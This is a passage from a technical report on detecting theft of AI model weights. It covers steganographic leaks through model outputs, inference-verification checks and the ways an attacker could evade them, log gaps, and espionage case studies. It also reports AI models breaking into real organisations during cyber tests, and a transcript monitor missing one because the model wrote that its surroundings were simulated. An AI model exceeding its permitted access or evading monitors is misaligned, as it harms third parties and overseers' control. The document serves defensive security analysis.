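Brown and colleagues found that a thief could shrink weights sixteenfold or more with little loss. Developers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, but a thief can compress them further by accepting a file that is slow and expensive to restore.

The evidence is strongest for a small model with 1.5 billion weights. After roughly sixteenfold compression and some repair, its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at about tenfold compression, though the researchers spent far less on repairing it. They also compressed a model with 70 billion weights up to 160-fold and found that the restored weights stayed close to the originals, but they did not fully test how well the model then worked.

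It is therefore uncertain how far a thief could shrink a frontier model. A developer should still plan for sixteenfold or more, since underestimating the shrinkage could let a thief take the weights. RAND had already advised in 2024 setting limits as if the file were at least ten times smaller than it is, partly because a thief might find a fraction of the weights useful.

Alarms and caps set for the full file are therefore too loose. A two-terabyte file compressed sixteenfold takes up 125 gigabytes, so an alarm that goes off at half a terabyte would miss it. At RAND's limit of 5 per cent of the full file per year, the full file would take 20 years to leave and the compressed one 15 months. A top-priority state operation can last that long. Brown and colleagues also tried training a model to be harder to compress, but this made the compressed file only 3 to 10 per cent larger.

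### Why the daily chance of detection isn't constant

The formula for the chance of avoiding detection assumes that the chance of being detected is the same each day and independent of other days. Brown and colleagues used a daily chance of 0.1 per cent in their own estimates, reasoning that attackers would adjust their activity to keep it low. They call the value "highly situational", and no published measurement supports it or the 1 per cent used above.

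The chance of detection also depends on what the thief does, and the researchers acknowledge that they ignore how greater activity might raise it. If the chance of an alarm rises in proportion to the data sent per day, a thief gains nothing by hurrying, because the higher daily risk offsets the shorter duration. But many alarms go off only above a threshold. A thief who stays below it could continue for years with almost no risk from that alarm, and the formula would wrongly predict near-certain discovery.

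A more serious problem is that the days aren't independent. If the monitoring tools don't cover a route on the first day, they probably won't cover it on the hundredth. Imagine that the defenders have an even chance of watching the right route. If they are watching it, they have a 2 per cent chance of noticing the theft each day, and otherwise they have none. The average is still 1 per cent, but the 160-day theft now goes unnoticed 52 per cent of the time instead of 20:

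$$0.5 \times 0.98^{160} + 0.5 \times 1 \approx 0.52$$

For a long theft, it therefore matters more whether the defenders monitor every route than how sensitive each alarm is.

Some of the model's omissions make the thief's task look easier than it is. The model starts once the thief has reached the weights, so it leaves out every chance to notice the break-in. It also leaves out the work of compressing the file on the developer's own machines, which staff might notice. And it counts only detection before the theft is complete, although someone who finds the traces a month later can still stop the developer from relying on a false safety case, if the logs exist.

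### How logs fail

Developers keep logs for a limited time. If they keep them for 90 days, about as long as the federal agency in CISA's exercise kept some of its own, an investigator who looks into a 160-day theft on its last day will find records of only the last 90 days. A ten-day theft is worse for the investigator, because every record of it is gone within 100 days of its start.

Logs also have gaps. A machine may stop sending records because someone misconfigured it, its storage filled up, or an intruder switched off logging. The central system then receives nothing, which can look the same as a period with no activity to report. Each machine can therefore send a regular signal even when it has nothing to report, and staff can investigate when the signal stops. The central records can also omit whole systems. Anthropic's October 2026 roadmap gives January 2027 as the target for "comprehensive,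 centralized records" of its critical AI development. Until it has them, its staff would have to gather evidence for parts of any investigation from separate sources.

An intruder who controls the logging system can delete the evidence. At SL2, RAND recommends storage that accepts new records but doesn't allow changes to old ones. At SL4, it recommends sending the logs to a separate network through a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction, so that an intruder on the servers can't erase records already sent. The intruder can still make the servers send false records, so staff should compare the records with an independent source, such as the byte counts on the network equipment.

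False alarms are harder to fix. If a developer's systems make a million connections a day and the monitoring tool wrongly flags one in a thousand, the security team gets 1,000 false alarms daily. If the team has time to investigate only 50 alarms a day, chosen at random, it has about a 5 per cent chance of investigating a theft that the tool flags. The team can make the tool less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but the tool will then miss the thefts that send the least data.

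The servers that hold the weights offer a better chance of detecting theft than an ordinary office network does, because they do only a few kinds of work. RAND proposes that at SL4 every communication should match one of a small set of known patterns, and that staff should investigate any that doesn't. Brown and colleagues note, however, that the work of answering users varies so much from moment to moment that a thief's activity could go unnoticed.

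A decoy copy of the weights should cause few false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to open it, but RAND reports that many experts consider decoys ineffective. RAND also recommends a more direct test at SL4, in which software placed beside the weights continually tries to send data outside. If any data gets out, or if no alarm goes off, the developer learns about the gap before it has to rely on the logs. By repeating such tests over many months, the developer could also measure *p*, though only for the routes that the software tries.

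## Checking a model's outputs for hidden weight data

Even a developer that limits outgoing data on every other route has to let its public service send text to users. A thief who controls the server can hide pieces of the weights in that text. An accomplice outside needs only an ordinary account to ask questions and save the answers.

*Steganography* is the practice of hiding one message inside another. Suppose the thief and the accomplice agree that "big" means 0 and "large" means 1. Whenever the model could use either word, the server picks the one that matches the next bit of the weights file, and the answer still reads normally. A real scheme would do the same with any tokens that are about equally plausible.

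Filters on the text give little protection. A simple rule can block long strings of digits, and a second model can flag gibberish, but neither would catch a thief who hides data by choosing "large" where "big" was just as likely. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg and colleagues cite a proof that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden-message scheme can get past any practical test of this kind. Such schemes work because a language model normally picks at random among plausible next tokens, so the thief's picks look random too. The researchers propose recording the source of that randomness so that someone can check it afterwards.

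### Replaying an answer on a trusted machine

A computer calculates its "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. To choose the next token, the model gives every possible token a score. In one common method, the server then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. After "The cat sat on the", for example, the numbers might be:

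| Next token | Model's score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| sofa | 4.6 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| roof | 3.9 | −0.3 | 3.6 |

The model slightly prefers "mat", but with this seed an honest server has to write "sofa". Anyone who has the weights, the prompt and the seed can check that it did. Inference verification does this in five steps:

1. A gateway outside the suspect server logs every prompt, answer and seed, along with the versions of the model and software.
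2. A separate, trusted machine picks answers from the log at random.
3. It runs the model on each prompt and answer, and works out which token the seed prescribed at every position.
4. It compares those tokens with the ones the server sent, and scores each mismatch by how hard it would be to explain innocently.
5. The security team investigates large discrepancies.

The third step takes less computing time than generating the answer did. The trusted machine reads the finished answer in a single pass instead of producing it token by token, so it can process three to ten times as many tokens in the same time. It also predicts each token from the preceding tokens the server sent, so one mismatch doesn't invalidate the comparison for the rest of the answer.

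The developer can replay a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1 per cent of answers carry hidden data, about 460 random checks give a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and about 12,500 checks give the same chance of including at least 100. The number of checks needed stays the same however many answers the service sends.

### Harmless mismatches

A single mismatch in replay does not prove that something is wrong, because honest servers produce mismatches too. Chips round their results, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. For example, a machine that keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that up to 101.

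The order of the additions depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many other requests the server is handling. If "sofa" and "mat" had totals of 5.501 and 5.500, a rounding error could give "mat" the higher total.

Such swaps are rare. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that more than 98 per cent of tokens matched on replay, and that where they differed there were usually only two or three candidates. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times. At about 95 per cent of the points in the answers, the model always continued the same way.

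A thief can still pass off a token that carries hidden data as a harmless mismatch caused by rounding error, but only where two tokens are nearly tied. Rounding error could reverse a gap of 0.001, but in the table above "mat" lost by 0.3, which is far too large a gap for rounding error to reverse.

### The limit on what a thief can hide

Rinberg and colleagues don't try to guess how a thief would encode the weights. They calculate the most that any encoding could carry. If the check accepts only one token at some position, the thief has no choice there and can send nothing. If it accepts two tokens, the choice carries one bit, and if it accepts eight, three bits. For a whole answer:

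$$\text{hidden bits} \le \sum_t \log_2 |A_t|$$

Here $A_t$ is the set of tokens that the check would accept at position *t*. Without a check, the thief could choose any token in the vocabulary. Qwen3-30B-A3B has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so each token could carry about 17 bits, and a 500-token answer could carry about 8,500 bits. If the check accepted two tokens at ten of the positions and only one everywhere else, the same answer could carry 10 bits.

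The researchers tested four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, a small Qwen1.5 model and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. The check classifies a token as "safe" if rounding could plausibly explain it. A token that rounding could not plausibly explain is "suspicious" if it is among the model's top few choices and "dangerous" otherwise.

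On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check left a thief less than 0.5 per cent of the original capacity, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. It wrongly flagged about one honest token in 10,000 as dangerous. (The paper's abstract leaves out a per cent sign and so makes this error rate a hundred times larger.)

The researchers illustrate the slowdown with a one-terabyte model and "1000Gb" of traffic per day, and say the check would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200. These figures are right only if "Gb" means gigabytes. It normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits are only 125 gigabytes, so the theft would take eight days without the check and 1,600 with it. Compressing the model sixteenfold would cut the 200 days to 12.5.

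The 200-day figure also depends on how much text the thief can use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) converts the 0.5 per cent into about 0.1 bits per token and applies it to a worst case in which the thief controls 200,000 chips that each write 2,000 tokens a second. The thief could then send out hidden data at 40 megabits a second, enough to steal a one-terabyte model in under three days. By the same arithmetic, the theft would take about 20 minutes without the check. The check therefore slows the thief considerably, but three days may not be long enough for anyone to respond.

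### Adding up weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues leave the developer to decide how many tokens flagged as dangerous justify an alarm. At one false flag per 10,000 tokens, 250 answers with no hidden data, each 500 tokens long, would contain about a dozen flagged tokens. Staff who treated each one as a theft would soon stop paying attention, but if they waited for clearer signs, they might never catch a thief who leaked the weights slowly.

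*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) proposes a test that combines weak evidence from many answers. For each mismatch, the trusted machine records the *margin*, the gap between the two highest totals in the replay (0.3 in the table above). The test then uses seven yes-or-no questions about the whole answer. The first is whether it contains any mismatch, and the other six are whether it contains a mismatch with a margin above a given threshold, with thresholds ranging from about 0.04 to about 2.2. An answer counts at most once per question, however many mismatches it has, so the test doesn't have to assume that the tokens in an answer are independent.

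The researchers calibrated the test on answers from servers they knew to be honest. For each model, they used 125 answers to set the thresholds and another 125 to measure how often an honest answer resulted in a "yes" on each question. Because 125 is a small sample, they used a cautious upper estimate of each rate as the ceiling for normal behaviour.

The evidence for each question starts at 1. After every answer, the test multiplies it by

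$$1 + \lambda (A - q)$$

where *A* is 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no", *q* is the ceiling, and λ sets how strongly the test reacts. The test chooses λ from earlier answers only.

Suppose *q* is 0.1 and λ stays at 2. A "yes" then multiplies the evidence by 2.8, and a "no" multiplies it by 0.8. If an honest server gives a "yes" one time in ten, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. If a thief's changes produce a "yes" in half the answers, the evidence for that question typically passes 200 after about 13 answers.

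The alarm goes off when the evidence, averaged across the seven questions, reaches 200. A gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair games and can't borrow has at most a one in 200 chance of ever holding $200, however long they play. An honest server's evidence follows the same rule, so its chance of ever setting off the alarm is at most 0.5 per cent. The researchers allow another 0.5 per cent for the chance that calibration set a ceiling too low, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent over the whole life of the test. Staff can look at the evidence after every answer, for years, without raising that figure.

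The 1 per cent applies to one stream of answers. If a developer ran a separate test for each of a million accounts, it could get 5,000 false alarms even with good calibration. It could avoid nearly all of them by raising the alarm level from 200 to 200 million. Because the evidence multiplies, a thief who sets off the original alarm would then go undetected for only about 3.6 times as long.

### Which leaks the test caught

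Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the test against two attackers. The weaker one doesn't know the seed, so it picks among the model's most likely tokens without knowing which one the replay will produce. The stronger one knows the seed and hides data only where the top two tokens are almost tied, which is where most harmless mismatches occur. It can leak data faster by accepting wider gaps between the two tokens. The last three columns give the share of test runs in which the alarm went off within 250 answers.

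| Model | Weaker attacker: median answers before the alarm | Stronger attacker, about 0.01 bits per token | About 0.02 bits per token | 0.03 to 0.05 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The alarm went off in every run against the weaker attacker. It took longest on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but even there the attacker would have sent only about 60 bytes by the median alarm time. The alarm never went off on honest traffic, but the 1,000 runs for each model reshuffled the same 250 answers, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 separate trials.

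The researchers also tried a cruder alarm that goes off at the first "dangerous" token. It went off in nearly every honest run and in none of the runs with the weaker attacker. That attacker always sends tokens that the model scores highly, so the check labels them "suspicious" at worst. The attacker leaked an estimated 0.12 bits per token on Qwen3-30B-A3B, more than the 0.5 per cent limit allows, without sending one dangerous token. The limit therefore seems to hold only if the developer also restricts how many suspicious tokens a server can send.

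The stronger attacker did best on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, both mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. About 1.7 per cent of their tokens had harmless mismatches, three to four times the rate of the other two models, so the attacker had more places to hide data. The researchers warn that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause.

A safety case should assume the stronger attacker. A thief who controls the whole server can probably read the seed, unless the developer generates the random numbers on a separate machine and reveals them only after the server has committed to its choice. Both attacks, as tested, require the accomplice to see the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which Anthropic's service, for example, doesn't provide. A thief could leak data without those probabilities, but more slowly.

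### How long a slow leak would take

The leaks the test missed are slow. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so at 0.03 bits per token the thief would need about 270 trillion tokens. The imaginary cluster of 200,000 chips could generate that many in eight days, but a thief who can read only the answers sent to their own accounts would need much longer. If 200,000 accounts each received ten pages a day, or roughly 7,500 tokens, the theft would take nearly 500 years, or about 30 years with sixteenfold compression. Inference verification is therefore good evidence that such a thief has not extracted the weights through the model's answers.

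A theft on this scale would also involve hundreds of billions of answers, while the experiments stopped at 250. More answers keep adding evidence only if the thief pushes the rate of "yes" answers above the ceiling. With 125 calibration answers, even if none gives a "yes" to some question, the method still sets the ceiling for that question at 5.6 per cent. With 12,500 calibration answers and no "yes", the ceiling would fall to about 0.06 per cent. A large developer could easily collect that many, so it might catch slower leaks than the researchers did, though nobody has published a test of this.

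A thief may be able to evade this test by hiding data in only a small share of answers. In the experiments, every answer in an attack carried hidden data. If only one in a hundred does, the rate of "yes" answers rises by a hundredth as much and may stay below the ceiling. The developer can respond by grouping the answers by account or by machine and testing each group separately. Rinberg and colleagues say no single grouping is right, because the developer doesn't know in advance whether the thief will use one account heavily or thousands of accounts lightly.

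A more serious gap is that the test can miss the theft of small secrets, such as encryption keys. A typical key is 256 bits long. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief could send one in about 8,500 tokens, or 30 answers of the length that Qwen3-30B-A3B gave in the experiment. The test missed a leak at that rate even after 250 answers. If the thief has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights by another route, they need only the key to decrypt it. The absence of an alarm therefore doesn't rule out this kind of theft. To rule it out, a developer has to keep the keys away from the servers that answer the public.

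### Removing the thief's cover

If honest servers reproduced every token exactly, one mismatch would be enough to start an investigation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that statistical checks can limit how much hidden data outputs carry but can never rule it out, and that exact replay is more practical than people assume. In Cankaya's tests, standard software without special settings gave bit-for-bit identical results whenever the chip type, software and number of requests in the batch were the same, except for some models whose weights had been compressed in a particular way. The developer would need to log one extra number, the batch size, each time the model runs.

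Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. He demonstrated it on a model with 4 billion weights. A developer could use such a program to check a server without trusting a second machine with the same kind of chip.

The other approach is to make the server's arithmetic independent of the batch. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that earlier software modes for doing this took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal. Their own system took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long, on models with up to 70 billion weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a much larger model, also describes arithmetic of this kind and reports minimal overhead.

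These results suggest that the harmless mismatches are a temporary problem for a developer that controls its own servers. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary for services that run on several types of chip and several software versions. Anthropic may well be in that position, because its models run in the data centres of three cloud companies.

### What the developer has to trust

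Exact replay would still be worthless if the thief could tamper with the check. Rinberg and colleagues and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues state what has to be true for their methods to work:

| What has to be true | What a thief could do otherwise |
|---|---|
| The trusted machine runs the right code | Make it approve altered answers |
| The log is complete and nobody can change it | Send one answer and record another |
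| Nobody can predict which answers the machine will replay | Hide data only in the others |
| The server can't choose the seed | Generate many honest answers and send the one that fits the message |
| The trusted machine can't leak the weights itself | Steal the weights from there |
| The server was honest during calibration, and later traffic is similar | Make the leak look like normal behaviour |

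A server that can choose its own seeds can hide weight data in its answers. If it can try 1,024 seeds for each answer, it can pick the one whose answer encodes the next ten bits of the weights. Every token will still match on replay, because the server did use that seed.

The last row limits what the test can show about the past, because the guarantee covers only changes that happen after calibration. A thief who was already leaking data during calibration would raise the ceilings and could then leak below them undetected. The developer can reduce this risk by calibrating on a newly built server. It could then also replay old answers, if it has kept the prompts, answers, seeds and software.

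The check misses data leaks that don't change the text of an answer. A server can send data through the timing and order of the packets that carry an answer. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that sends packets at a fixed rate and in a fixed order, which removes most of this channel. A server can also stop partway through an answer, as if it had crashed, and encode up to 13 bits in the stopping point. If these stops are no more frequent than normal hardware failures, a large cluster can leak about 1,000 bits a day, which is far too little to steal weights but enough for a few encryption keys. The check also misses model extraction, because the attacker learns about the weights from unaltered answers, which match on replay. Nor does it cover weights carried out on a drive or stolen from a copy on a research cluster.

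### Whether any developer uses it

No frontier developer appears to have reported using inference verification to protect its weights. Anthropic has the closest connection, since its employee Keri Warr co-wrote the *DiFR* paper, the 2025 paper on weight exfiltration, and the 2026 paper on the sequential test. Rinberg and colleagues thank someone in their acknowledgements for insights from putting the scheme into practice, but don't name a company or describe the system.

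Developers have a reason to adopt replay even if they aren't worried about theft, because it also finds bugs. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It prevented the model from choosing its most likely tokens and put Thai and Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. A developer that installed replay to catch such faults would already have most of what it needs to look for hidden weight data.

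To use the result in a safety case, the developer would have to say what share of answers it replays, since when, and how it protects the log and the seeds. It should also plant test leaks at several speeds and report which ones it detected. All the published detection rates come from open models with at most 32 billion weights, run under controlled conditions with one request at a time. A busy public service will have more harmless mismatches than those tests did, unless the developer has removed them.

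## How often espionage goes unnoticed, and for how long

The published tests of output checks measure how often a check catches one kind of theft in a laboratory. Records of real break-ins are more relevant to the detection premise because they cover how long intruders went unnoticed in ordinary networks and how someone eventually found them.

### What investigators found in 2025

Mandiant, a security consultancy owned by Google, investigates break-ins and publishes annual statistics on them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations carried out in 2025. The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder goes undetected, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities and are therefore insiders with logins that the victim gave them.

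The overall median is low partly because many attackers want the victim to know. A ransomware gang locks a company's files and then demands money, so it has to announce itself. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives the share of cases in which each party first revealed the intrusion:

| Who revealed it | All cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own organisation | 52% | 41% |
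| An outside organisation | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

The share of cases that victims found themselves has risen from 43 per cent in 2024. Someone who steals weights to keep using them will not announce the theft, so the more relevant figures leave out the cases that attackers revealed. Of the remaining cases, victims found about 60 per cent themselves and learned of the other 40 per cent from outsiders. A developer whose evidence is "we have noticed nothing" is relying on its own detection alone, unless it also has reason to think that an outsider would have told it about a theft.

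The longest intrusions in the 2025 data involved BRICKSTORM, a hidden access program that spies install on network equipment such as routers and remote-access gateways. Security software usually can't run on these devices, and they have little storage for evidence. The mean dwell time in BRICKSTORM cases was 393 days. This isn't directly comparable with the median of 122 days, because a few very long cases can raise a mean.

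Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. An investigator who arrives on day 393 of an intrusion would have records only from day 303 onwards, and none showing how the intruder got in or what left the network during the first ten months. Some intruders also clear logs and disguise which files they changed. Mandiant warns that a victim without forensic proof may have to assume, and disclose, the worst-case theft. The same rule would suit a safety case. A developer that finds a year-old intrusion on a network holding weights, and has no logs for most of that year, can no longer claim that nobody has copied them.

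### Why the median is not a detection probability

All these figures describe only detected intrusions. An intrusion has no measured dwell time until someone finds it, so those still undetected can't affect the median.

Suppose five spies break into five companies. The companies find three of them, after 30, 122 and 400 days, and never find the other two. The median of the known dwell times is 122 days, but the companies have caught only two of the five spies by then, because the median leaves out spies who are never found. With 200 undiscovered spies instead of two, the median would still be 122 days, but the companies would have caught only about one spy in a hundred by then.

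The chance that a victim notices a spy within 122 days is therefore half the share of spies that victims eventually notice. That chance is 40 per cent if victims eventually notice 80 per cent of spies, and 5 per cent if they notice 10 per cent. Mandiant's median is compatible with either, so a developer can't use the median to claim that it would probably have noticed a theft by now.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they estimate how long patients survive, because some patients are still alive when the study ends. They can correct for this because they know how many patients enrolled. The same correction isn't possible for espionage, because nobody has a full list of break-ins at companies and spies know only about their own.

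The figures have other weaknesses. If espionage is growing, many intrusions are too recent to have lasted long, which lowers the median duration of those found so far. Espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the attacker groups Mandiant saw in 2025, up from 8 per cent in 2024. Mandiant also sees only the victims it investigates, and they may be better or worse than a frontier developer at noticing intruders.

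Dwell time is measured from when the intruder enters, not from when data is stolen, which can make the figures look worse for defenders than they are. If staff find an intruder on day 122, the intruder may still have been looking for the weights, in which case the staff prevented the theft. But the intruder could also have copied the weights on day 10 and spent the remaining time reading email.

A researcher who wants to know how many intrusions go unnoticed has to start from the attackers' records and then check which victims knew. Researchers can do this with red-team exercises, and the defenders in CISA's published exercises mostly did badly. They can do it with real thefts only occasionally, when a thief's own files come to light. Individual cases can't establish a rate, but they show what led to discovery.

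### The engineer who copied Google's files

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google had much of the monitoring an auditor would hope to see. A data-loss prevention system monitored and logged certain transfers out of the network, and Google kept records of uploads to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. If someone's account logged in from one place while their badge opened a door in another, the security team received an alert.

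From May 2022 to May 2023, Ding took more than 1,000 confidential files by pasting their contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. His job allowed him to read the material, and the copies no longer looked like the originals. During the same year he accepted a role at one Chinese start-up and soon afterwards founded another, without telling Google about either.

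Google's monitoring detected Ding once, when he uploaded more files from China to a second personal account on 2 December 2023. An investigator questioned him within a week. Ding said that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads, and Google did not find them until later.

Google did not suspend Ding's access or search his past network activity until three weeks later, when it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of his start-up. The search revealed the year of uploads. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building on three days when Ding was in China. By this time Ding had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

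About 19 months passed between the first upload and its discovery. The logs had recorded the theft, but nobody examined them in a way that would reveal it until outside news gave Google a reason to. How long Google kept the logs mattered a great deal, because with 90 days of records, the search on 29 December would have reached back only to the end of September, almost five months after the main series of uploads had ended.

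The estimated number of stolen files also grew, from more than 500 in the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) to more than 1,000 in the version filed eleven months later.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. On 1 September, the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google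 engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If that is accurate, a disorganized thief without state backing evaded the monitoring of one of the world's most capable technology companies for a year. He also pitched a company on a public stage a month before resigning, which a trained intelligence officer would probably not have done.

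### The software update that carried spies

SolarWinds sells a program called Orion that organisations use to monitor their networks. Russian intelligence officers had broken into SolarWinds by September 2019. They first tested whether they could slip harmless code into Orion, and then added a backdoor to updates that the company released from March 2020. SolarWinds signed these updates as genuine, and about 18,000 customers installed them.

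The spies used the backdoor against only a small fraction of those customers, including about nine US federal agencies and 100 companies. The program stayed dormant for up to two weeks before it made any outside connection, and its traffic resembled Orion's normal traffic. In June, the spies removed their tools from the system SolarWinds used to build its software.

FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant, discovered the intrusion in December 2020. Someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account to receive login codes. A member of the security staff asked the employee about the phone, which turned out not to be the employee's. FireEye's investigators then learned that intruders had stolen the company's hacking tools. They traced the entry point to Orion.

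The spies entered SolarWinds about 15 months before they were discovered, and the first infected update went out nine months before. During those nine months, thousands of organisations had the backdoor on their machines, including many with good security teams. The US Justice Department noticed strange traffic from one of its servers running SolarWinds' Orion software in the spring of 2020 and called in outside experts, but no one recognised what it was.

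The SolarWinds breach was in one respect easier to discover than a targeted theft of weights would be. Its victims shared a supplier, so one alert victim was enough to warn all the others. If a spy breaks into a single AI developer with tools made for that job, there are no other victims who might raise the alarm.

The intruders' route through Orion is also worrying for a developer. Customers used Orion to monitor their networks for problems, and it needed wide access to those networks to work. A developer's own monitoring tools could give an intruder the same access.

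### The spy in the FBI

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, first sold secrets to Soviet military intelligence in 1979. He stopped and resumed several times, and was spying for Russia when colleagues arrested him in February 2001, more than 21 years after he began. For much of his career he worked in counterintelligence, the part of the FBI that looks for foreign spies.

The FBI and CIA knew for years that somebody was betraying them, because they were losing agents and operations. In 1994 they arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had sold many of the same secrets as Hanssen. Ames's spying explained most of the losses, but not all. Investigators then looked for a second spy and spent years pursuing another CIA officer, who was innocent. Meanwhile, Hanssen searched the FBI's computer records to see whether anyone was investigating him.

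The investigators finally identified Hanssen after the FBI paid a former Russian intelligence officer about $7 million in 2000 for material from Russian files on the spy. The Russians didn't know the spy's name, but the material included a recording of his voice and a plastic bag with his fingerprints on it. An agent who listened to the tape expected to hear the CIA officer but recognised Hanssen's voice.

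Until then, Hanssen could not have appeared in any statistic about how long spies go undetected. His case also shows that discovering one theft can make another harder to find. If a developer catches a careless thief like Ding, its staff may attribute every odd log entry from that year to him and stop looking.

Hanssen had to pass on secrets for years to be useful to Moscow, and each delivery risked exposing him. An employee who steals a model's weights needs to succeed only once. The record of long-serving spies may therefore overstate how easy it would be to catch an insider who steals weights.

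### When the intruder kept a full record

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Although the break-ins were accidents, they are useful evidence about detection because the transcripts recorded every action the models took, whether or not a victim noticed.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins by models that were trying to find secret information hidden in a simulated network. The prompt incorrectly stated that there was no internet access. The earliest break-in took place in April. One model took passwords and keys from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application. A third obtained a security company's credentials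 and used them to enter more of its systems.

Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July. When it published its account, it had reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had detected the activity, and was still trying to contact the third. Later in the account, Anthropic describes all "the affected organizations" as not having noticed, but this is firmly established only for the two it had reached.

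The models used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, and were easier to notice than a spy would have been. A longer assessment published in September (Anthropic, 2026) found that the runs took between 10 and 34 hours of active work and that the models never tried to conceal evidence of their actions.

Two victims are far too few to estimate how often organisations fail to notice a breach, and these two weren't typical. A model that tries thousands of targets will get into the ones with the weakest security, which may also have the weakest monitoring. A frontier developer should be better at noticing a breach. But neither organisation would have appeared in breach statistics if Anthropic had not called, so they are examples of the cases that dwell-time figures leave out.

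Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, whose test environment the models were using, knew about the open connection until July. Anthropic began looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by the next day. As at Google, the records had existed for months before news from elsewhere prompted someone to search them.

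### How the first search missed an incident

The July search covered 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic used AI agents to choose and review transcripts quickly, but the agents missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access.

Anthropic found the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. The set included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic missed the break-in for about seven months, including the weeks after it published what looked like a complete count.

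It then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which a Claude model then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The second result is more trustworthy than the first, mainly because it did not depend on Anthropic correctly guessing which tests had internet access. The wider search also found the four known incidents again, which is a useful check but a limited one, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The search might still have missed an unfamiliar kind of incident.

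An investigation into stolen weights would fail in the same way if staff searched every server they knew about but had forgotten one copy of the weights. A developer that reports a clean search should therefore also report how it decided where to search and whether anyone looked for places it had missed.

The September assessment also describes a test of whether one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reads transcripts after the event, would have caught the incidents. It would probably have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify its actions as causing no real harm. When the researchers gave the monitor only the actions and their results, without the model's reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent of the actions.

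Ding's explanation to Google's investigator had a similar effect. He gave an innocent reason for the upload Google had caught, and Google did not search his earlier activity for another three weeks. In both cases, records of the suspect's activity were better evidence than the suspect's explanation.

### Whether weights are easier to guard than documents

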